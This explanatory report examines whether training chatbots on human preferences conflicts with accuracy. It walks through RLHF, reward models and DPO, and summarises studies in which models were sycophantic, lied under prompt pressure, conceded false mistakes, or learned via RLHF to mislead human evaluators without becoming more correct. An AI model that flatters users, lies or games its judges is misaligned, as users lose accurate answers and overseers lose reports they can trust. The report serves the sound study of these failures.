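# Whether training chatbots to give acceptable answers conflicts with answering accurately

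## How chatbots are trained on human preferences

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that writes text one short piece (a token) at a time, which its developer has adapted to hold a conversation. In part of that adaptation, a person or another model compares possible answers to a question and picks the better one, and training then makes similar answers more common. The people who pick can be mistaken about the facts, short of time, or pleased by answers that repeat their own opinions, so training a chatbot to give answers that people approve of may conflict with training it to give accurate ones. Whether it does depends largely on what is rewarded at each stage of training and who decides.

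### Predicting text

The first and largest stage is pretraining, for which a developer assembles an enormous body of text. Anthropic, describing its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that models generate. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Written out, the objective is to maximise the sum, over all positions t, of

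log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

The pretraining objective does not measure whether a statement is true. Pretraining teaches a model many facts, because knowing them helps it predict pages that state them, but popular falsehoods are also easy to predict in the places where people repeat them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer would want the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The objective also does not account for how much an error matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate the bad writing in the data along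 with the good.

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Asked for the capital of France, such a model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

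Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same next-token objective but changes the data. The model trains on questions followed by good answers, and the loss counts only the answer tokens, so the model learns to reply rather than to predict what users will ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations written by hired annotators. Because this method is still imitation, it can only be as good as the examples, and excellent answers take time and skill to write.

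### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based training relies on the fact that recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one. The modern form of the method comes from work outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had a ready reward formula. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Readers preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues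 then applied the method to many kinds of instructions, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in essentially the same way later in 2022. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, which this report calls the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are whole answers. The base policy writes several answers to one prompt, and a judge ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and they collected rankings on 33,000 prompts.

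Next, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning pairwise contests into ratings, connects that number to the judge's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

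Christiano and colleagues compare r to a chess player's Elo rating, because the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded comparisons.

Suppose the question is whether Einstein failed mathematics at school. Answer A says that he did not and that the story is a myth. Answer B says that he did, and adds an encouraging remark about late bloomers. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge will choose A. If the judge chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the update widens the gap slightly. If the judge chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the update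 narrows the gap almost three times as strongly because the prediction was further off. Einstein's actual school record affects the calculation only through the judge's choice.

Human judges also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because under the basic formula mistakes become vanishingly rare when one option scores much higher than the other. Annotators on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels were not used in training with about 70% accuracy, which is close to the limit set by noise in the labels.

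The reward model now stands in for the judge. The policy, which starts as a copy of the base policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. Left to itself the process would chase the highest score wherever it lay, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for straying:

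maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x)).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training and π_base the base policy, and E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In this case, it is the logarithm of an answer's probability under π minus the logarithm of its probability under π_base, averaged over the answers that π gives. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often gives answers that π_base would almost never give. The developer sets β, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

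Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from settling on a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also tested the effect of optimising more strongly for the reward model's score. Annotators found that light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, quality fell while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

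The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal policy takes the base policy's odds between any two answers and multiplies them by exp(gap/β). Go back to Einstein, and suppose that the base policy repeats the myth (B) 80% of the time and corrects it (A) 20% of the time, with no other answers possible. The reward gap is still 1 in favour of A. With β = 1 the share of A rises to 40%, with β = 0.5 to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to above 99.9%. The middle case shows the trade. Moving A from 20% to 65% gains 0.45 in average reward and costs 0.24 in penalty, whereas going all the way to 99% would gain 0.79 and cost 0.77, leaving almost nothing. Had the judges liked B better, the same arithmetic would have entrenched the myth.

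Best-of-N selection is a shortcut that aims at much the same target as reinforcement learning but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The base model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that this often achieves more reward for a given KL divergence than elaborate reinforcement learning. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) credits Yang and colleagues with showing that, in the limit, best-of-N optimises the same penalised objective as reinforcement learning.

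Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution so that β · log(π/π_base) serves as the reward. A developer can then fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons, making each preferred answer more likely and each rejected one less likely relative to the base policy. As with RLHF, the resulting policy reflects the judges' tastes.

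### Who the judge is

"Human feedback" comes from people in quite different positions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. Such annotators see someone else's question, several answers side by side and a page of instructions. They have to guess what the questioner meant, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators also have an employer to satisfy. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to match the researchers' judgments and monitored how often they did (77% of the time on one subset). Lambert still lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

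The instructions given to annotators can put accuracy second. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". InstructGPT was still more accurate on one measure than GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Because GPT-3 had been neither fine-tuned on examples nor trained on comparisons, the improvement cannot be attributed to the comparisons alone.

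Users who click thumbs up know what they meant, and they feel the tone of a reply in a way that a contractor reading a stranger's conversation may not. But they often ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, and they usually see one reply with nothing to compare it to, though some products show two and ask them to choose. They may want a fact, or they may want encouragement. According to Lambert, whether developers train on these clicks or only use them to compare models varies by product. Lambert also relays a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the replies, given the risk of sycophancy, the habit of endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear.

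The third kind of judge is another language model. Lambert says this practice began with GPT-4-class models, the first that could score answers reliably. An AI judge costs far less than a person and can apply a long written standard to millions of answers, none of which affect it. Its judgments depend on its prompt and its own training, which normally included human preferences, so it can indirectly reproduce the tastes of earlier annotators. Academic studies find that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. They don't disclose how much of each they use.

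Whoever the judge is, a pairwise comparison records which answer won but not why it won or how strongly the judge felt about it, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) observe in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* The data therefore don't distinguish an answer that won for its sources from one that won for its warmth. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer was only preferred to the alternatives shown, and all of the answers, including the chosen one, may have been wrong.

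### What developers combine now

By 2026, training on comparisons is one of several methods used after pretraining. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert divides this stage into fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer against a known solution or a test. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to write down, while verifiable rewards build skill in areas such as mathematics and code.

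The fullest public descriptions of training come from developers who release their models' weights. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 in 2024 on about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, relied more heavily on verifiable rewards for its reasoning model R1. It trained the model on checkable problems early and at large scale, then used a mix of verifiable rewards and preference reward models in a last round to prepare it for general use. Several developers have since switched to training a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4), then teaching one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the final model writes.

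Some developers also write down principles for their models. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model compares answers using a short list of principles, some of which draw on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and its judgments replace human ones in training. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, though Lambert notes that outsiders cannot tell how the document affects the instructions that annotators receive.

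Preference data can also record correctness instead of taste. For example, a developer can take a mathematics problem, label a correct solution "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected", and train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the pair. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that most commercial chatbot providers still depend heavily on RLHF, that direct preference optimisation and Constitutional AI are also in use, and that providers disclose little about the process.

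## What separates an accurate answer from an acceptable one

An accurate answer is true, does not mislead, and is no more confident than the evidence allows. An honest answer reports what the model represents as true, whether or not it is true. An acceptable answer is one that the judge approves of, or prefers to the alternatives, given what the judge knows and can see. A recorded preference can therefore favour a correct answer, a charming wrong one, or the less wrong of two incorrect ones.

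Each property can occur without the others. If we assume that the question of whether Einstein failed mathematics at school has only two possible answers, "he failed" is false and "he passed" is true. We also assume that the judge approves of any answer that matches the judge's own belief. The model's internal representation, the judge's belief and the answer can each be either "failed" or "passed", and the eight resulting cases cover every combination of the three properties.

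| Model represents as true | Judge believes | Model answers | Accurate | Honest | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He passed | He passed | He passed | yes | yes | yes |
| He passed | He failed | He passed | yes | yes | no |
| He failed | He passed | He passed | yes | no | yes |
| He failed | He failed | He passed | yes | no | no |
| He failed | He failed | He failed | no | yes | yes |
| He failed | He passed | He failed | no | yes | no |
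| He passed | He failed | He failed | no | no | yes |
| He passed | He passed | He failed | no | no | no |

A model is sycophantic when it represents the truth but repeats the judge's mistake. When the model shares the mistake, its answer is honest but earns the same approval. A judge who reads only the answers cannot tell these cases apart, although they need different remedies, because the honest model lacks a fact that the sycophantic model has but does not report. A sycophantic answer can also be accurate, as when a model represents a myth as true but denies it because the judge does, so a model that always repeats its judges' views is right exactly as often as they are.

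### Honesty and truthfulness as standards

Honesty is the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it requires some access to what the model represents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty (stating something the system represents as false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood the system represents as true). Researchers can sometimes tell which has happened by examining the model's internals. When they cannot, the document treats honesty as having no operational definition.

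Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, relied on behaviour instead. They gave each model a prompt containing a reason to misstate a particular fact, then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers were consistent, they treated them as the model's belief, and they counted the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. In about 1,500 such tests, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). These were models of early 2025, and the pressure to lie came from the prompt. The results therefore show that honesty and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but not that preference-based training causes this.

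Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, ask which property society should demand of AI systems. They define three:

Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.

Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.

Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system states only what it believes, so it can still say false things if its beliefs are false. If it is also undeluded, meaning it believes only what is true, it must be truthful.

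Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness over honesty as the standard because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a neural network to believe something. Under an honesty rule, a developer could escape blame by building a system too opaque for anyone to read its beliefs. It is also hard to judge whether an answer is honest when many systems produce it together. They compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false, where the company has arguably lied even though the spokesperson has not.

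Another of their objections applies directly to training for approval. Suppose that judges reward a model for repeating the Einstein myth, and a separate check penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs. Correcting the myth would pass the check but lose the reward, whereas the model could satisfy both by coming to believe the myth. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. The sycophantic model becomes honest because it now shares the judges' mistake, but its answers are no more accurate.

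Truthfulness is a difficult standard to apply because somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues propose prohibiting only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. What counts as unacceptable depends partly on wording, so a statement that is more likely to be true than not could still break the rule if it sounded far more certain than that. But the evaluators who apply the rule also have blind spots. A developer who trains a model to pass their evaluation is still training it to win approval, though from better-informed judges who apply a stricter standard.

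### Correctness, approval and the score used in training

In RLHF there is a further step between the judge and the model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards, each of which assigns a number to a question and an answer:

- R* is what the developer really wants, such as correctness.
- R_human is the rating that people give in practice, usually as individuals working against the clock.
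- R_train is the cheap automatic substitute that training optimises, usually a reward model fitted to human preferences.

R_human differs from R* because human raters are fallible. They take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and approve of flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their ratings reproduces these flaws and adds errors of its own.

The gap between R* and R_human is the gap between accuracy and acceptability, whereas the gap between R_human and R_train is a modelling error. For example, a reward model might learn that approved answers often contain bullet points, and then give high scores to nonsensical bulleted answers that people would reject. Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries are an example of this error. More data can reduce it, but a reward model that matched R_human perfectly would still reproduce every mistake its judges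 make.

People can notice and reject nonsense formatted as bullet points, but they are less likely to notice an answer that exploits a weakness they share with the reward model. For instance, if people fall for rhetoric, a reward model trained on their choices will probably reward it. A policy that learns to use rhetoric will then raise both the reward model's score (R_train) and human approval (R_human) without improving correctness (R*). Wen and colleagues proposed this hypothesis, and in their experiments approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

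Developers also have to measure R*. Wen and colleagues note that this is usually done by combining the verdicts of experts who have no time limit. Those experts are judges too and can be wrong, so their combined verdict is good evidence of what is accurate but does not define accuracy.

### Hard cases

A judge who knows every fact might still prefer a comforting falsehood to a painful truth, so knowledge alone does not make approval match accuracy. If the judge also ranked the more accurate answer first every time, approval would always select the most accurate answer. The two standards would still be distinct, because the judge would approve of the answer for being accurate, and it would be accurate even without the judge.

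An accurate answer has to be true and also stated with the right degree of confidence. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) reports a conversation in which a chatbot without access to a clock said it was 3:47 in the afternoon in Tokyo. That guess would be right for one minute a day. A judge who checked a Tokyo clock during that minute would approve of the answer, even though the chatbot had no grounds for it. To reward accuracy in the full sense, the judge has to see what the answer is based on as well as whether it is true.

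A judge can also reject a true answer for good reasons. Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, or that our galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars. Even a careful, unbiased hunter-gatherer could find these claims incredible. An explanation might help, but only as far as the judge can follow and check the evidence.

When evaluators cannot settle a question, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident claims on either side and allowing claims with suitable caveats. They would even let a system suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees, because a ban on unorthodox views could protect a mistaken consensus. The flat-Earth answer would then be acceptable under their rule even though it is false.

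True statements can mislead. Suppose a user asks how an investment fund is doing, and the model replies that it gained 40% last year. The figure is correct, but the fund lost 60% the year before, so someone who invested £100 two years ago now has £56. A user who doesn't know about the earlier loss may be delighted with the reply. Evans and colleagues call a system narrowly truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and broadly truthful if it also avoids misleading people, speaks clearly and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They want systems to be broadly truthful but base their standard on the narrow version, because the broad one is too vague to enforce. To catch misleading answers, they rely on follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind, but this works only if the user thinks to ask. The fund answer is narrowly truthful but not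 accurate in the sense defined above.

An answer can also be accurate but of little use. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 9% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive asks how likely they are to have the disease. One answer is that the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, or 1/99 × 10. Another is that out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so the chance is about 9%. Both answers are accurate, so a judge who prefers the second makes no factual mistake and picks the one a patient can use.

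Acceptability includes qualities that accuracy does not. DeVilling discusses the four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. One requires speakers to say only what they believe and have evidence for. The others concern how much to say, whether it is relevant and whether it is clear. An answer can be accurate without meeting these other three. A model that answered every question with "Paris is the capital of France" would never state a falsehood. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that states nothing and believes nothing is trivially truthful and honest. Developers therefore also need some measure of whether an answer helps the person who asked, and human approval is one such measure.

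For some requests, acceptability is almost the only thing to measure. If a user wants a warmer opening line for a wedding speech, the user's own approval is close to being the standard, though a hired annotator's approval is not. Many requests mix taste with fact. A poet might ask whether a poem is moving, which is a matter of opinion, and whether a particular magazine is likely to publish it, which calls for a forecast that can be encouraging but wrong.

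### Three senses of conflict

The claim that acceptable answers conflict with accurate ones can mean three things. Here, a(x, y) is the accuracy of answer y to question x, and r(x, y) is the judge's score.

- A difference in aim means that different standards define a and r, even if they select the same answers.
- A difference in optimum means that on some question x, the answer with the highest r is not the most accurate one available.
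- A difference in outcome means that the trained model is in fact less accurate or less honest than it was before training, or than other training would have made it.

By definition, accuracy and acceptability always differ in aim for factual questions. They do not always differ in optimum, because if a judge always ranks the more accurate answer first, the same answer is best by both standards. Researchers have to compare judges' choices with answers known to be right to find a difference in optimum, and measure trained models to find a difference in outcome.

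Training a model to give the answers judges prefer may not reduce its overall accuracy, even when some of those answers are wrong. For example, a model might answer each of 100 factual questions correctly 60% of the time before training. On 90 of them, judges prefer the accurate answer, and training raises accuracy to 95%. On the other 10, judges prefer a popular myth, and training lowers accuracy to 10%. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 86.5%, although the model is now far worse on the 10 questions where the judges are mistaken. If the judges had known all the answers, training would have raised accuracy to 95% on every question, so their mistakes lower overall accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

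Whether this training made the model more or less accurate depends on the test. A critic could fairly say that accuracy fell, citing a test made up mainly of popular myths, while a defender could fairly say that it rose, citing a test of ordinary facts.

The strength of training also matters, since under a heavy KL penalty the judges' favourite myth becomes only slightly more common in the model's answers. Even when judges don't prefer inaccurate answers, a faulty reward model can steer the policy towards inaccurate answers that nobody likes. In Wen and colleagues' terms, R_train has then failed to follow R_human, so the harm isn't evidence for or against a conflict between human approval and the truth.

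### Are such systems indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers make the broader criticism that chatbots are indifferent to whether their answers are true, and that even a correct answer is therefore a kind of accident.

The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. According to Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. Bullshit can therefore be true. The bullshitter misrepresents what they are doing, by posing as someone trying to inform. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the people of a town are what makes it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and wants only to seem sincere.

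Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish soft from hard bullshit: both are speech or text produced without concern for its truth, but only hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. In a recorded explanation, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries describes the hard kind as an attempt to deceive people about "the nature of the enterprise".

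Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have come from a design whose purpose is to produce convincing, human-like text rather than true text. They claim more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, because it presents itself as a person taking part in a conversation.

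Their argument mainly concerns next-word prediction, but DeVilling makes a similar case against RLHF. DeVilling argues that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and a pleasant tone, none of which shows that an answer is true. DeVilling concludes that the training signal is "structurally" indifferent to truth and that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that a model gains nothing by replacing a false answer with a true one.

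Training on judges' preferences can favour true answers even if nobody tells the judges to reward truth. Suppose that judges compare two equally polished answers, one true and one false. They know the right answer 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The true answer wins 30% + 35% = 65% of comparisons, which gives it an advantage of log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, under the Bradley-Terry formula. Now suppose that the false answer sounds more confident, and that judges who don't know the facts choose it 80% of the time. The true answer then wins only 30% + 14% = 44% of comparisons, a disadvantage of about 0.24. The judges' knowledge still helps the true answer, but not enough to offset the effect of the false answer's confident style. How often real judges resemble either group is an empirical question.

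*The Polite Liar* does not establish whether training chatbots to give acceptable answers conflicts with answering accurately. DeVilling describes the work as conceptual and its examples as illustrative. The paper cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over those of physicians. That study did not assess accuracy separately, so it cannot show whether the evaluators passed over more accurate answers for better-written ones.

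DeVilling is more persuasive on confidence. A model might assign 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and get 35 of them right. Its internal estimates would be perfectly calibrated, because they match how often it is right. But if it states every answer flatly, users cannot tell that they should doubt it, and those who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling proposes that training should reward answers for sounding as confident as the evidence warrants, but concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence.

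Fisher, a critic of the charge that chatbots bullshit, doubts that a machine without a mind can be indifferent to truth, or can even say anything. Wind in the trees may make a sound like "shhh", but it is not telling anyone to be quiet. She therefore suggests a definition that does not depend on mental states: a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question without first assessing the content for truth or falsity. A developer could prevent this by having the model check its claims against outside sources before it answers. The sources need not be good, so a model could stop bullshitting and still be inaccurate, just as a person who sincerely relies on a bad newspaper may be wrong but is not bullshitting.

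In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) replies that bullshitters have an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but we wouldn't call that bullshit. Routledge adds that a device can track something indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge's academic version of the argument, draws on different philosophical accounts of what it means for an artefact to have a function.

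The argument from training objectives has a gap. An objective determines how training changes a model's parameters, but the trained model need not have that objective as a goal. Schools reward pupils with marks, and some pupils learn history as a result, because knowing history is a dependable way to get marks. Similarly, a model selected for approval may come to represent what is true and report it, if that usually earns approval.

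Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, suggests how rewarding truthful answers could make a model more accurate. When a model answers without writing out any reasoning, it probably draws on many documents in its training data rather than weighing the evidence. Feedback that rewards truthful answers gives more weight to the kinds of source that tend to be right. The result resembles a weighted vote, which can be more reliable than most individual people but fails where nearly all the sources share an error. Evans calls parts of this account speculative, but reports that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 were more truthful than their base models after RLHF that specifically targeted truthfulness. The judges in that training were looking for accuracy, so the comparison does not show what happens when judges mainly want to be pleased.

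There is also some evidence that models internally represent when they are making things up. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a model's inventions to a pupil's guesses in an exam. Training rewards lucky guesses, so the model gives its best guess even when it is very unlikely to be right. According to the essay, researchers who look inside a model while it is inventing an answer find activity in features associated with deception. If that pattern holds generally, "indifference" is the wrong word, because the model would be tracking how doubtful its answer was and leaving the doubt out, which is a failure of honesty.

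In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues suggest a way to test for indifference to the truth without deciding whether a model has beliefs or cares about anything. Their definition of an AI "lie" depends partly on whether the answer would have changed if the facts had been different, or would have followed whatever benefited the speaker. A model trained for approval benefits when the judge approves of its answer. Where judges can check the facts, they usually approve of the accurate answer, and a model can learn to follow either the facts or the judge's approval. A model that reports what it represents as true (a "direct translator") and one that predicts what the judge will accept (a "human simulator") then give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the reward alone cannot show which one training has produced.

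## Do people prefer accurate answers?

The argument that approval conflicts with accuracy starts from the claim that judges reward something other than accuracy when they compare answers. They certainly do sometimes, but this matters only if other qualities, such as agreement with the user, often outweigh the truth. Whether they do depends on who the judge is and what the question is about.

### What winning answers have in common

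In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Because all five assistants had been trained on human feedback, the researchers then looked for the cause in human preference data.

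They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons that Anthropic had gathered from crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Each feature φ had the value +1 if answer A had more of the quality, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if neither stood out. The researchers then fitted

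P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of named qualities, so the weights α measure how much the judges rewarded each quality. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

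No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Small weights like these can combine to favor either the accurate answer or the agreeable one. Suppose that being more truthful raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 54%, and that matching the user's views raises it to 56%. In log-odds, the advantages are 0.16 and 0.24. An answer that endorses the user's mistake will then be preferred to an otherwise identical correction 52% of the time. If the correction is also clearer, and that adds another 0.16, the correction will be preferred 52% of the time.

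The regression doesn't show that judges like falsehoods. Users are often right, in which case an answer that matches their views is also accurate. GPT-4 labelled which answer was more truthful, and its errors would tend to make truthfulness look less important to the judges than it was.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares preferred and rejected answers in three datasets to test whether people favour answers that validate the user. The preferred answers were more validating, but only modestly, and often where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. The results also varied by dataset. Judges often favoured the more validating answer in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of users, and in Chatbot Arena, a website where real users vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries chose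 among four answers, they often penalised validation. These results weaken the explanation that models flatter users because annotators generally like agreement, but they are compatible with a narrower one, that some groups of judges favour agreement on some questions.

Reward models add preferences of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models on pairs of answers, one of which had been altered to be, for example, longer, vaguer or more flattering. Overall, reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, but their preference rates for vagueness and jargon differed from people's by more than 50%. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the preference for jargon is a modelling error, whereas people share the preference for agreeable answers. Language models acting as judges favoured agreeable answers more strongly than people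 did.

### Choosing between a myth and its correction

Preference data rarely records which answer was true, so Sharma and colleagues also built a direct test. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast that debunks health fads and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, and GPT-4 generated the rest. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 thought each was to be true.

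In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a misconception above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the agreeing replies, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing replies higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so the difference between their scores came from how much they explained. A reward model can therefore score a false answer above an unexplained true one without scoring false answers higher in general.

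Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each explained correction with a reply that agreed with the misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues point out that the workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the agreeing replies did not flatter them. When they chose wrongly, it was most likely because they couldn't tell which reply was right. The test is also harsher than ordinary annotation, because few annotators face a falsehood picked from thousands for its persuasiveness. But training also selects for high-scoring answers, so the test may be relevant to what a trained model eventually produces.

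The researchers checked this by using the Claude 2 reward model to choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. This reduced sycophancy overall, because the reward model often rated truthful replies higher. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% with an ideal judge that always picked a truthful reply if there was one.

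Results were also mixed when the starting model had no instruction to flatter. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and fine-tuning on examples probably contributed too.

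### Advice and flattery

The people in these tests judged replies written to somebody else. There is stronger evidence that users like agreement when they judge replies about their own lives, although in those cases there is often no fact to check.

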